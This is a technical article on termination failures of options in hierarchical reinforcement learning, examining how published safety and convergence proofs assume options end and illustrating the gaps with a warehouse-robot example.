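# Termination failures of options in hierarchical reinforcement learning

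## Options, how they end, and the three ways ending can fail

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act. An option is an action that extends over time, such as picking up an object or travelling to a distant city. Each option has a low-level policy that acts step by step until a termination rule returns control to a higher level, which then picks the next option. Hierarchical reinforcement learning uses options so that the higher level can choose among a handful of them instead of thousands of small movements.

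A termination failure occurs when an option does not end the way the higher level expects. The option may run forever, stop too early or stop in the wrong state. These failures matter for safety because engineers usually check a hierarchical agent on a small model in which every option is one step. The result applies to the real agent only if every option ends in time and in a state that its designer declared for it.

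### Markov decision processes and options

Options run inside a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step t, the agent is in a state sₜ and takes a primitive action aₜ. The environment then returns a reward rₜ₊₁ and moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, with probabilities that depend only on sₜ and aₜ. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected sum rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Some tasks are split into episodes, each ending in a terminal state, after which the task restarts.

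Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, defined an option on such a process as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- The intra-option policy π chooses primitive actions while the option runs.
- The termination function β gives, for each state, the probability that the running option ends on arriving there.

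Suppose the agent starts an option in sₜ. It takes an action according to π, and the environment moves to sₜ₊₁. The option then ends with probability β(sₜ₊₁). If it doesn't end, the agent takes another action according to π, and the same test follows in sₜ₊₂. When the option ends, a policy over options selects the next one from those whose initiation sets contain the current state. In *call-and-return* execution, each option runs until its own termination function ends it, so the higher level never interrupts a running option. *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* (2017) traces this scheme to a 1998 paper by the same three researchers.

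The termination test happens when the agent arrives in a state, not when the option starts, and a gridworld in the 1999 paper shows why this matters. The grid has four rooms, each with two hallway cells leading out of it. Each room has one option per hallway, which walks the agent to that hallway from anywhere in the room. β is 0 inside the room and 1 outside it, including in the hallways. The agent may also start the option from the room's other hallway, where β is already 1. Because the option takes one step before the first test, it can still cross the room. If the test came at the start, the option would end immediately. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) does test β at the start, because this suits its derivations, so a reader who carries an option model from one paper to another has to check which convention each one uses.

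A Markov option ends or continues depending only on the current state, so it cannot have a timeout, which depends on how long the option has been running. Sutton and colleagues allow timeouts by using semi-Markov options, in which actions and termination may depend on everything that has happened since the option started.

The end of an episode also ends whatever option is running, which can hide an option's failure to end by itself. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, train an agent to estimate the probability that a whole option will run safely, and then to choose risky options less often. In their driving gridworld, an option takes the agent to the next intersection in one direction. Every episode has a fixed step limit, so no option can run forever, whatever its β. A warehouse robot may have no such limit, and then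 its options must end by themselves.

### A robot that crosses to a door

A warehouse robot might have an option named "cross to the door". The option has four states: the start, the middle of the floor, the door, and a pocket at the side of the floor. The table gives β and the next-state probabilities under the option's policy.

| Current state | to start | to middle | to door | to pocket | β in this state |
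|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| middle | 0.08 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0 |
| door | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| pocket | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The door's row is empty because the option ends when the robot reaches the door. From the middle, the robot usually reaches the door, sometimes slips back to the start and tries again, and occasionally rolls into the pocket, which it never leaves under this policy. The pocket lies in a forklift lane, where the robot has a 1% chance of being hit at each step. A hit does not end the option, because β is 0 in the pocket.

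The initiation set contains only the start, because nobody would plan a crossing from inside a forklift lane. Sutton and colleagues find it natural to let a Markov option start wherever it might continue, which would add the middle and the pocket. The designer declares that the option stops only at the door.

### The semi-Markov theorem

A policy over options makes a decision only when an option ends, so its decisions come at irregular intervals. A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) models this by letting actions take varying amounts of time. Sutton and colleagues prove that an MDP with any set of options, each run to termination, is an SMDP. They consider the result nearly immediate from the definitions and give only a proof sketch, but credit Ronald Parr with a detailed proof of a very similar result.

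In the sketch, the SMDP's states are those of the MDP and its actions are the options. The SMDP also needs an expected discounted reward for each pair of state and option, and "a well-defined joint distribution of the next state and transit time". Sutton and colleagues argue that the MDP, π and β determine the reward and the distribution, because an option's outcome depends only on the option and the state where it started.

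This shows that the probabilities exist. It does not show that they add up to one. Let P(s′, k | s, o) be the probability that option o, started in s, stops in s′ after exactly k steps. Then, for any option at all,

Σ P(s′, k | s, o), summed over all s′ and all k ≥ 1, = 1 − Pr(o never ends from s).

The Markov property determines every term on the left, but not whether the last term on the right is zero. When the robot rolls into the pocket, there is no next state or finite transit time, so the joint distribution of the two sums to less than one. The theorem's condition that each option runs "to termination" in effect assumes that this sum is one, and the proof sketch doesn't establish it.

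Later authors often state the condition explicitly. Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, restate the theorem and allow only sets of options that end in finite time with probability 1. They also require that in every state where an option may end, at least one option can start. Otherwise an option could end properly and leave the agent with no option to start next.

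### The multi-time model and what discounting hides

To plan with options, an agent needs a model of where each one leads. Sutton and colleagues use a *multi-time model*, which combines where an option stops with how long it takes:

p(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ γᵏ · P(s′, k | s, o), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The transition model sums, over every possible duration k, the probability of stopping in s′ after k steps, multiplied by γᵏ. A separate reward model gives the expected discounted reward while the option runs. If planning aims only at discounted reward, an option that never ends causes no error. Its discounted reward is finite, and every s′ correctly gets weight zero because the option never stops there.

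A safety argument needs more than that, because slowness and non-termination can produce the same entry in the multi-time model. With γ = 0.9, an option that always reaches s′ in exactly ten steps has the entry 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349. So does an option that reaches s′ in one step with probability 0.387 and otherwise runs forever. The entries of any discounted model sum to less than one, so a sum below one does not show that an option might run forever.

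A theorem can also assume discounting instead of termination. MAXQ splits a task into a hierarchy of subtasks, and a theorem in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* covers either discounted MDPs or episodic ones in which all deterministic policies are "proper", meaning that they terminate with probability one. Using the discounted case of such a theorem therefore does not show that the subtasks terminate.

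With γ = 1, the multi-time model becomes the stopping distribution, which gives the probability of stopping in each state from a given start. If these probabilities sum to less than 1, the difference is the probability that the option runs forever. Harutyunyan and colleagues use this undiscounted model and assume that from every state the option can reach some state where β is above zero. They need this assumption because their algorithm trains options to stop in a small, predictable set of states, and an option that never stops, whose model is all zeros, would score perfectly. Their learned options did not collapse in this way, but they left open how to guarantee the assumption for learned options in general.

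Research on average reward, where the agent maximises its reward per step over an endless run, has no discount factor to lean on, and its authors state what they need of an option's running time:

- *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) requires a finite expected running time from every state.
- *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) requires a nonzero chance that the option ends within as many steps as there are states, wherever it starts.
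- Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*, require a finite second moment, that is, a finite average of the squared running time.

For Markov options on a finite set of states, these conditions are roughly equivalent if they hold from every state. If the chance of ending within n steps is at least ε from every state, the chance that the option is still running after m·n steps is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which shrinks fast enough to make the mean and second moment of the running time finite. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs* (2022) proves that the mean is finite in a different way. The proof adds an artificial end state to the MDP, sends the option there whenever β ends it, and treats the running time as the time taken to reach that state. A policy that reaches that state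 with probability one is called proper. By extension, a *proper option* is one that ends with probability one from every state in its initiation set.

Ascari and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that the option always ends within some fixed number N of steps. If we remove the pocket from the robot example, so that the middle leads only to the door or back to the start, the option becomes proper, but no such N exists because the robot may slip back any number of times. Ascari and colleagues use the bound to prove that their recursive equation for an option's safety has exactly one solution. Some condition of this kind is necessary because, if an option circles forever through perfectly safe states where β is 0, the equation only sets each state's safety value equal to that of the next, and any constant between 0 and 1 solves it.

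### Effect sets and the high-level model

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, define the effect set of an option as the set of all states the agent can be in after executing the option from anywhere in its initiation set. This set depends on how the option actually behaves, and in a large system nobody may know it exactly. From here on, *effect set* means the set the designer declares, the states in which the designer says the option stops. The claim that the option can stop only in those states needs evidence.

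A *high-level model* is a decision process in which each option is a single action leading from its start to its stopping state. One form is the plan graph of Konidaris and colleagues, which suits options whose stopping states do not, in practice, depend on where they began. The graph has one node per option, and an edge from option A to option B if A's effect set lies inside B's initiation set. The agent plans by finding a path through the graph. High-level models can save a lot of work. For a simulated playroom with a 33-dimensional state space, Konidaris and colleagues built a symbolic model that an off-the-shelf planner solved in a few milliseconds. Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, stacks such models, so that the actions at each level are options over the level below. He notes that once the agent has computed a plan graph, it can discard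 the tests that tie the graph to low-level states. Any doubts about termination must be raised before then, because the agent cannot detect termination problems from the graph alone.

These definitions do not record an option's failure to end. By the 2018 definition, the exact effect set of "cross to the door" is the door alone, because β is 0 everywhere else. The declared effect set is therefore correct, and an engineer who compares the two sets will find no fault. In the extreme case, an option that never ended from any start would have an empty effect set. The empty set is a subset of every initiation set, so the plan graph would have an edge from that option to every option in the graph. Konidaris and colleagues call a plan feasible when the agent can execute it with probability 1, but their formal condition rules out only plans in which an option stops where the next one cannot start,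 so the two agree only if the options end.

### Running forever, stopping early, stopping elsewhere

In the robot's high-level model, "cross to the door" is one action that leads from the start to the door with probability 1. The real option is not proper because some of its runs enter the pocket and stay there. Its stopping distribution from the start therefore sums to less than one. Every forklift collision happens during one of these runs, which the high-level model leaves out. An engineer who examines only the states where the option stops will find no collisions at the door and conclude that the option is safe.

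Early termination means that an option ends before it produces the outcome specified in the high-level model. Suppose a faulty sensor sometimes reports the door when the robot is still in the middle, which in effect raises β there from 0 to 0.05, so some crossings end halfway. If the next option is "open the door", the robot either cannot start it or starts it away from the door. Here the early stop is outside the effect set, but an early stop can also fall inside it. If the designer had declared a looser effect set containing both the middle and the door, the halfway stop would be inside the set, but a plan that relied on the robot being at the door would still fail.

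An option can also terminate outside the effect set its designer declared. Setting β to 1 in the pocket removes the first failure, because every run of the robot's option now ends with probability one, which makes the option proper. But some runs now end in the pocket, which is outside the effect set. A timeout can do the same, because it ends the option wherever the robot is.

Stopping away from the target is not always a fault. The hallway options of Sutton and colleagues each aim at one hallway but sometimes end in the other, because one primitive action in three goes in the wrong direction. The planner can account for this because its model of each option includes both hallways. The robot's high-level model, by contrast, contains only the door. If no option can start in the pocket, the robot stays there after its crossing option ends, still in the forklift lane and at a 1% risk with every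 step.

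## Finding the termination assumptions in a high-level safety proof

A safety proof must check the high-level model and also show that the real options behave as the model describes. Papers often show the second part in a few lines, which contain most of the termination assumptions. Some papers number and name these assumptions, but others leave them in a definition or in a phrase such as "run to termination", where they are easy to miss.

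### How to read the proof

The reader first lists every point where the proof moves from the state in which an option starts to the state in which it stops. At each of these points, the proof needs the option to end. The reader then asks by when it must end, in which states, and who or what detects that it should end. Each of these needs gets a mark:

- *Proved*: the authors derive it from something else, such as the transition probabilities.
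- *Assumed*: the authors state it as a condition, perhaps inside a definition.
- *Silent*: the proof depends on it, but the authors do not state it.

An engineer can check a proof's stated termination assumptions on the real system, but may not know to check the unstated ones, which makes them riskier.

A proof might conclude that the warehouse robot opens the door without coming to harm because "cross to the door" leads from the start to the door, the door is a safe place, and "open the door" can start there. This proof assumes that the crossing ends, but some crossings stay in the pocket forever. The crossing doesn't have to end by a deadline unless something else depends on the door being open in time. It does have to end only at the door, and this holds because β is 0 everywhere else. The proof also doesn't cover detection. Formally, β depends on the robot's true state, but a real robot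 has to work out from its sensors whether it has reached the door.

A termination claim is easier to test if it includes a deadline. A single run can refute the claim that an option always ends within ten steps. If the claim is only that the option will end eventually, no finite observation can refute it, because the option might still end later.

Proofs often assume termination implicitly, through ordinary phrases such as "next state", "on completion" and "eventually". Calling the stopping probabilities a "distribution" also assumes termination, because the probabilities in a distribution sum to one. For example, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* gives each subtask its own set of terminal states and includes a theorem that every subtask defines a semi-Markov decision process. According to the proof, the end state and duration of each child subtask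 have "a well defined, stationary distribution" because the subtasks follow fixed policies. Fixed policies keep the probabilities from changing over time but do not guarantee that they sum to one.

In the paper's pseudocode, the agent keeps its running subtasks on a stack and checks only the top one for termination. If a child subtask never ends, its parent cannot end either, even when the parent's task is complete.

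### Partial and total correctness

In program verification, a program is *partially correct* if every answer it returns is correct, and *totally correct* if it also always returns an answer. The same distinction applies to options. "If the crossing ends, it ends at the door" is a claim of partial correctness, while "The crossing ends, and it ends at the door" is a claim of total correctness. An option that never ends satisfies the partial claim vacuously, because it has no stopping state that could be wrong.

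For programs that make random choices, both kinds of correctness become probabilities. *Reasoning about Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (2016) uses one function for the probability that a program ends and brings about a chosen event. A second, "liberal" function gives the probability that the program either does this or runs forever. For the robot, the event is stopping at the door. Let h(s) be the probability of this event from state s. One step of the option gives:

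h(start) = h(middle)

h(middle) = 0.90 + 0.08 · h(start) + 0.02 · h(pocket)

h(pocket) = h(pocket)

The last equation is true for any value of h(pocket), so the equations have many solutions. If h(pocket) = c, then h(start) = (0.90 + 0.02c) / 0.92. With c = 0, h(start) is about 0.978, which is the true probability that the crossing ends at the door. With c = 1, h(start) is 1, the probability that the crossing either ends at the door or never ends. The robot's option is therefore partially correct with probability one, although about one crossing in 46 never reaches the door.

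The total and liberal probabilities are, respectively, the least and greatest solutions of the same equations. *Relatively Complete Verification of Probabilistic Programs* (2020) takes the least solution for a loop because it deals with total correctness. *Foundations for Entailment Checking in Quantitative Separation Logic* (2022) describes the liberal value of a loop as the greatest solution. When a proof defines a probability by a recursive equation, the reader should therefore check which solution it uses, or whether it shows that there is only one.

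A small loss of probability can grow when an agent chains options. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) points out that chaining two option models gives another option model of the same form, which lets an agent plan at several levels. The combined model also includes the loss from each option. If a plan includes ten crossings like the robot's, the chance that all ten end at the door is about 0.978¹⁰, or 0.80, but a planner that uses the partial claim would calculate it as 1.

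### Safety at stopping states and safety at every step

An option is safe at stopping states if it never returns control in an unsafe state. It is safe at every step if the agent never enters an unsafe state or suffers harm while the option runs. A high-level model that contains only starting and stopping states can establish safety at stopping states. An option that never ends is vacuously safe in this sense, whatever happens while it runs, because it never returns control.

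The robot's option stops only at the door, so with probability 1 it does not stop in an unsafe state. But a robot in the pocket avoids a collision for n steps with probability 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so a forklift eventually hits every robot that stays there. The probability that a crossing is free of collisions at every step is about 0.978.

Neither termination nor safety at every step implies the other. A robot could drive down the forklift lane and still end its crossing at the door, or it could circle forever in an empty aisle without any risk. A *reach-avoid guarantee* covers both because it gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target set without entering an unsafe set.

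One way to let a planner account for harm is to include it in the option's model. In *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the planner combines options using both their probability of success and their probability of violating a constraint. The model also includes when events happen. A planner with such a model can reject an option that ends in a good state but often causes harm on the way.

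### A compositional proof with time limits

*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis et al., 2021) introduced a method for proving that a set of learned options completes a larger task with at least a given probability. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal et al., 2023) extended the method to agents that see only part of their environment and added a full proof.

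Each option is called a subsystem here. A subsystem c has a set of entry conditions I, in which it may start, and a set of exit conditions F, which it tries to reach. It also has a policy and a time horizon T, the maximum number of steps it may take. The subsystem ends when it reaches F or has taken T steps. Its specification requires it to reach F within T steps with probability at least p from every state in I.

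Suppose the robot's crossing has a horizon of four steps. It reaches the door in two steps with probability 0.90. It can also slip back once and reach the door in four steps, with probability 0.08 × 0.90 = 0.072. The crossing therefore meets its specification for any p up to 0.972.

Neary and colleagues also require the subsystems to be *composable*. For any two subsystems, the exit set of one must lie either entirely inside the entry set of the other or entirely outside it. If the robot's exit set were the middle and the door, and "open the door" could start only at the door, only part of the exit set would lie inside the entry set. The subsystems would not be composable, because whether the second could start would depend on where the first had stopped.

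The high-level model groups environment states in which the same subsystems can start, and represents the final target's states as a goal state. It also has a failure state, from which no further subsystem can start. Choosing subsystem c leads to its successor state with probability p and to the failure state with probability 1 − p.

Theorem 1 states that if every subsystem meets its specification, the real system reaches the target with at least the probability calculated in the high-level model. The proof goes through these steps:

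1. List all the paths in the high-level model that reach the goal. The sum of their probabilities is the probability of success in the model.
2. For each of these paths, collect the real runs that use the same subsystems in the same order and complete each one within its horizon.
3. Show by induction that these runs together are at least as likely as the path. Each new subsystem multiplies the path's probability by p, and the probability of the real runs by at least p.
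4. Add up the probabilities of the real runs. No run belongs to two paths, and every run reaches the target, so the sum cannot exceed the real probability of success.

The induction works because the specification covers every entry state. Even if one subsystem leaves the agent in a difficult part of the next one's entry set, the next one must still succeed from there with probability at least p. For the robot, if "open the door" has p = 0.99, the model gives a success probability of 0.972 × 0.99, or about 0.962, for the whole task.

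### Who stops a subsystem

The proof requires each subsystem to have ended whenever the high-level policy chooses the next one. Theorem 1 assumes that the subsystem reaches a state in the exit set F within the horizon T, and somebody must establish this for each learned policy. In their experiments, Neary and colleagues estimated each p from 300 trial runs.

The 2023 paper also assumes that some mechanism stops a subsystem when it first reaches an exit condition. It treats this as easy if the agent can observe its full state. Otherwise, the agent must recognise the exit from its observations, or the designer must build an external mechanism. The 2021 version has the same rule for ending a subsystem but does not discuss what would carry it out or how the exit would be detected.

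Under the specification, a run succeeds if it touches the exit set at any time before the deadline, even if the robot does not stop there. Suppose that on 5% of arrivals the robot's sensor misses the door, and the robot walks on and does not come back in time. The robot still reaches the door in time with probability 0.972, but it stops there with probability 0.972 × 0.95, or about 0.923. A test that records only whether the robot reached the door will give the higher figure, so the proof will use a value of p that is too high.

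In one experiment, the agent sees only a small image of its surroundings, and Neary and colleagues again assume that the subsystems stop once they reach an exit. The results show that the agent can learn to travel using images, but not that it can tell from an image when to stop. In another experiment, the agent rolls a ball through a continuous labyrinth. The exit set requires the ball to be within 0.5 metres of a given point and moving no faster than 0.5 metres per second, so the detector needs both position and speed.

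Their proof also uses a slightly different stopping point from their stopping rule. The rule stops a subsystem when it reaches F. The proof switches to the next subsystem when the run enters the next high-level state, which can contain more states than F. This does not affect the result, because the induction also works if the switch happens at F, but an implementation should follow the rule.

### What happens after a missed deadline

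If a subsystem runs out of time, the high-level policy makes no further choices. This is sound for a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal, because the model treats every missed deadline as a failure. If the real agent reached the goal after missing a deadline, its true probability of success would only be higher than the bound.

After its four steps, the robot has reached the door in 97.2% of runs, is in the pocket in 2.16%, and is back at the start in 0.64%. The high-level model puts the last two groups in the same failure state. From the start, the robot could safely try again, but if it is in the pocket and nobody moves it, a forklift hits it within the next hundred steps with probability of about 63%. The theorem gives the same bound whether someone rescues the robot immediately or leaves it there all day.

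The theorem does limit collisions to at most 2.8% of crossings in this example, because every run that reaches the door in time is free of collisions. But a robot that makes a thousand crossings a day could still miss its deadline about 28 times a day, and the proof doesn't cover what it does next. An engineer needs a separate safety argument for those cases, such as one based on a fallback controller that leads to a safe place from wherever the robot may be.

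The theorem is about reaching a target, so even before the deadline it covers safety only if the environment model rules out reaching the target after an unsafe event. In the labyrinth that Neary and colleagues use, touching lava fails the task, so a run that reaches the goal cannot have touched lava. The robot's option, however, does not end when a forklift hits the robot. If the robot could leave the pocket after a collision and still reach the door in time, the run would count as a success under the theorem. To prevent this, the engineer can add a permanent failure state to the environment model and send every collision there.

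These conditions held in the labyrinth experiments, where the task was to reach the goal with probability at least 0.95. In a grid version with 1,600 states, each action had a 10% chance of producing another action's effect. The shortest route led through rooms with lava, and the subsystem for one of these rooms needed a success probability of 0.97. After its full training budget of 500,000 steps, it had reached only 0.88. The algorithm then used the high-level model to choose a route around the lava, and trained the subsystems on that route until the whole system met the requirement. The model's predictions closely matched the measured success rate throughout training.

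### Shielding whole options

A *shield* changes an agent's choices to make unsafe behaviour less likely. Ascari and colleagues build one for options.

They start with a set of rules that gives the probability that a primitive action is safe in the current state. The safety of an option is the expected product of these probabilities over all the steps of a run. If an option takes two steps that are each safe with probability 0.9, for instance, its safety is 0.81. Let P(safe | s, a) be the safety of action a in state s, and P(safe | s, o) the safety of running option o from s. The option's safety then satisfies a recursive equation:

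P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) · ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o) ) ]

Here E is the average over the action a and the next state s′. If the option ends in s′, only the safety of the current action counts. If it continues, the agent multiplies the safety of the current action by the safety of the rest of the run.

The agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it learns the option's safety from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for s towards the value the equation gives with the current estimate for s′. The shield then multiplies the probability of choosing each option by its estimated safety and rescales the results to sum to one.

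Ascari and colleagues use their bound of N steps on an option's running time to prove that the equation has only one solution. They start with two different guesses for the safety values and apply the equation repeatedly to each. After k rounds, the gap between the two results is at most the original gap multiplied by the largest probability, over all starting states, that the option runs for more than k steps. This probability is zero after N rounds, so every initial guess leads to the same values, which are the only solution.

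The same argument works under the weaker assumption that an option ends with probability one from each of a finite number of states. The chance that the option is still running after k steps then shrinks to zero as k grows, and so does the effect of the initial guess. The solution is still unique, but the agent approaches it gradually instead of reaching it after N rounds. The robot's crossing without the pocket has no such N, but if the middle leads to the door with probability 0.92, after six rounds the initial guess can change the result by at most 0.08³, or about 0.0005.

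### What the recursion returns for an option that never ends

Without any termination assumption, the result can depend on where the agent's estimates start. In the driving gridworld of Ascari and colleagues, the action "stop" always counts as safe. During school-time, which lasts for a whole episode, pedestrians stand on the shortest route to the goal. Suppose a designer adds an option called "wait until the road is clear" and removes the episode's step limit. During school-time, the agent stops, finds the road still blocked, and stops again. Every step is safe and β is always 0, so every number between 0 and 1 solves the equation, as in any perfectly safe loop.

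The version of the method that stores its estimates in a table starts each entry at 0.5. An update would move 0.5 towards 0.5, so the estimate would never change. An entry that started at 0 or 1 would also stay there. In a loop of two states with estimates of 0.2 and 0.9, applying the equation to both at once would swap the two numbers each time.

The shield would use these numbers even though none of them measures the danger of waiting. Suppose the agent is equally likely to choose the waiting option and another option whose true safety is 0.9. With an estimate of 0.5 for waiting, the shield lowers the probability of choosing it from 50% to 36%. With an estimate of 1, the shield raises the probability to 53%. In both cases, the agent can still choose the waiting option, and it will wait forever the first time it does.

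The warehouse robot shows the effect in an option that usually ends. When forklifts pass through the pocket, each step there is safe with probability 0.99, so the pocket's safety value must equal 0.99 times itself. The only solution is 0, which gives the crossing as a whole the correct value of 0.978. If the pocket is instead a harmless alcove, its value can again be any number c, and the crossing's safety value is (0.90 + 0.02c) / 0.92. With c = 0.5, this is about 0.989, which matches neither the probability that the crossing ends safely (0.978) nor the probability that no harm ever occurs (1).

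If the option is certain to end, these two probabilities are the same, so the equation has only one solution. Ascari and colleagues note that a maximum duration or a limited episode length satisfies their assumption. But β in their equation depends only on the next state, so a time limit enters the equation only if the state includes a clock. Their table has entries for position, school-time and option, but no clock. This need not cause a problem for the options they tested, which travel to the next intersection. But a step limit outside the state would not by itself make the solution unique for an option that loops.

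The proof does not restrict the states in which an option can end, so an option gets no penalty for ending just before a dangerous situation. The shield can take the danger into account when it chooses the next option, but only if some available option is safer than the others. If all of them have an estimated safety of 0.01, rescaling restores their original probabilities and the shield has no effect. Ascari and colleagues assume that the safety rules are correct and the sensor readings are noise-free. They take the options as given and do not discuss how an agent would recognise an intersection.

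The experiments tested the method on two maps, with ten training runs per setting. On the larger map, an agent that learned the safety estimates during training committed 87% fewer violations than one that used the same options without a shield. On the smaller map, the agent sometimes had to repeat its previous action, which made it hard to brake in time. The option shield led to 75% fewer violations there than a shield that checked one action at a time, and 98% fewer if the agent had learned the safety estimates beforehand. These are large improvements, but the step limits, 800 on the larger map and 250 on the smaller one, kept every option from running forever.

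### Termination assumptions in published proofs

Other proofs handle termination differently. *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur, 2020) lets an option end when it enters any subgoal region other than the one where it started. Its bound on the agent's reward relies on discounting, so it can hold even if an option never reaches such a region. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the environment resets with probability one under any policy.

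*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) instead proves a lower bound on the probability that the agent reaches its target, using a certificate whose value must fall on average at each step until it does. If the agent violates a safety constraint first, it keeps following its current policy indefinitely. The guarantee does not cover what happens after the violation, just as the guarantee of Neary and colleagues does not cover what happens after a missed deadline.

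The table lists the main proofs discussed so far, with the termination assumption that each one makes.

| Proof | What it needs | Mark | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton and colleagues: options form a semi-Markov decision process | Every option ends with probability one | Silent, apart from the words "to termination" | The probabilities of the next state and duration sum to less than one |
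| Fruit and Lazaric: the same result | Every option ends with probability one, and another can then start | Assumed | The same, or the agent has no option to choose |
| *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*: subtasks form semi-Markov decision processes | Every child subtask ends with probability one | Silent | The probabilities of the end state and duration sum to less than one |
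| *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*: convergence of learning | All deterministic policies end with probability one, or rewards are discounted | Assumed | Total reward may be infinite |
| Konidaris and colleagues: feasible plans | Every option in the plan ends with probability one | Silent | A plan that passes the check can get stuck |
| Harutyunyan and colleagues: learning where to stop | From every state, the option can reach a state where β is above zero | Assumed | An option that never stops gets a perfect score |
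| Average-reward convergence proofs | A finite average running time, or a related condition | Assumed | Reward and running time over a whole option may be infinite |
| Neary and colleagues: lower bound on reaching a goal | Each subsystem reaches its exit in time with probability at least p, and something stops it there | Assumed | The real probability of success may be below the bound |
| Ascari and colleagues: safety of an option | The option always ends within N steps | Assumed | The safety equation may have many solutions |
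| Delgrange and colleagues: error of a learned model | The environment resets with probability one under any policy | Assumed | The error bound, which grows with the average episode length, may be infinite |
| Žikelić and colleagues: reach-avoid guarantee | The agent reaches its target with at least a given probability | Proved, from the certificate | Without the average decrease, the certificate can show only that the agent avoids unsafe states |
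| Jothimurugan and colleagues: bound on reward | Discounting, with no separate termination condition | Assumed | Total reward may be infinite; even with discounting, the bound does not show that options end |

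## Testing whether an option can run forever

Most of these proofs require every option to end with probability one. If an option runs on a finite set of states with known transition probabilities, a short calculation shows whether it will end with probability one. The same calculation gives the stopping distribution, and so the probability that the option never ends.

### The test for a finite set of states

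1. *Build the chain.* Once the option's policy is fixed, there are no choices left to make, and the option moves between states as a Markov chain. The probability of moving from s to s′ is p(s′ | s), the average of the MDP's transition probabilities over the actions that the policy might take in s.
2. *Split each move.* A move from s to s′ ends the option with probability p(s′ | s) · β(s′). With probability p(s′ | s) · (1 − β(s′)), the option arrives in s′ and continues.
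3. *List the states in which the option can be running.* Start with the initiation set and add every state that the option can reach through continuing moves.
4. *Look for traps.* Mark every listed state from which a single move can end the option. Then mark every state with a continuing move to a marked state, and repeat until nothing changes. Any states left unmarked form a trap.
5. *Solve for the stopping distribution.* Let h(s) be the probability that an option running in s eventually stops in a given state f. Set h to zero in the trap, and solve the following equation for all the marked states together:

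h(s) = p(f | s) · β(f) + Σ p(x | s) · (1 − β(x)) · h(x), summed over all states x

The option is proper exactly when step 4 leaves no state unmarked. Every move from an unmarked state leads to an unmarked state where β is zero, so an option that enters one never ends. Any unmarked states therefore form a *closed* set, meaning that the chain cannot leave it.

Setting h to zero in the trap gives the least solution, as total correctness requires. Harutyunyan and colleagues use the same equations but test β at the start of each step.

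Steps 3 and 4 depend only on which probabilities are zero. If the robot rolled into the pocket once in a million moves instead of once in fifty, the crossing would still fail the test. An engineer who leaves out a rare move because it never appeared in the data may therefore pass an option that can run forever.

The test also works for options whose policy or termination depends on the past, if the engineer adds the relevant memory to the state. The memory must take only finitely many values, or the chain becomes infinite.

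### The test applied to the robot

The crossing can be running in the start, the middle or the pocket, but not at the door, where β is 1. The test marks the middle first, because one move from there can end the option at the door, and then the start, because it leads to the middle. The pocket leads only to itself, so it stays unmarked and the option is not proper.

With h(pocket) = 0, step 5 leads to the same equations as total correctness did, so the option stops at the door with probability 0.90 / 0.92, or about 0.978. The robot gets stuck in the pocket with the remaining probability, 0.02 / 0.92, or about 0.022. It takes about 2.2 steps on average to reach either the door or the pocket. The average running time of the option is still infinite, because some runs never end.

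After 32 crossings, the robot is more likely than not to have got stuck. If it stays in the pocket, a forklift hits it after 100 steps on average, so the probability of getting stuck is also the probability of a collision, unless somebody moves the robot first.

### Why a reachable stopping state is enough

Assumption 1 of Harutyunyan and colleagues requires that from every state, the option can reach some state where β is above zero. In a finite chain, this guarantees that the option ends with probability one:

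1. From each state, there is a path to a state where the option may stop. The shortest such path has at most as many steps as there are states, n.
2. The option follows this path and stops with some positive probability, unless it has already stopped on the way.
3. There are only finitely many states, so the smallest of these probabilities is also positive. Call it ε.
4. In every n steps, the option therefore has at least an ε chance of ending. By the bound given earlier for average-reward proofs, the chance that it runs forever is zero.

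The assumption is stronger than a proper option needs. Harutyunyan and colleagues let an option start in any state, so their assumption covers every state. If the robot could never roll into the pocket, the crossing would end with probability one from the start, but the assumption would still fail because the pocket would still exist. The test avoids this problem by listing only the states where the option can be running.

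The assumption also puts no limit on how long an option takes. Suppose the designer sets β in the pocket to 0.001. Every crossing now ends with probability one, but a robot that enters the pocket stays there for about a thousand steps on average if nobody moves it. In about 91% of these cases, a forklift hits the robot before the option ends.

### Infinite sets of states

The third step of the argument fails in an infinite chain. The chance of ending soon may be positive in every state but approach zero from one state to the next, so that it has no smallest value.

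Suppose the robot has an option called "clear the loading bay", which ends when no boxes are left. At each step, a new box arrives with probability 2/3, or the robot removes one with probability 1/3. If the bay has unlimited space, there are infinitely many states, one for each number of boxes. The option can reach the empty bay from every state, so Assumption 1 holds.

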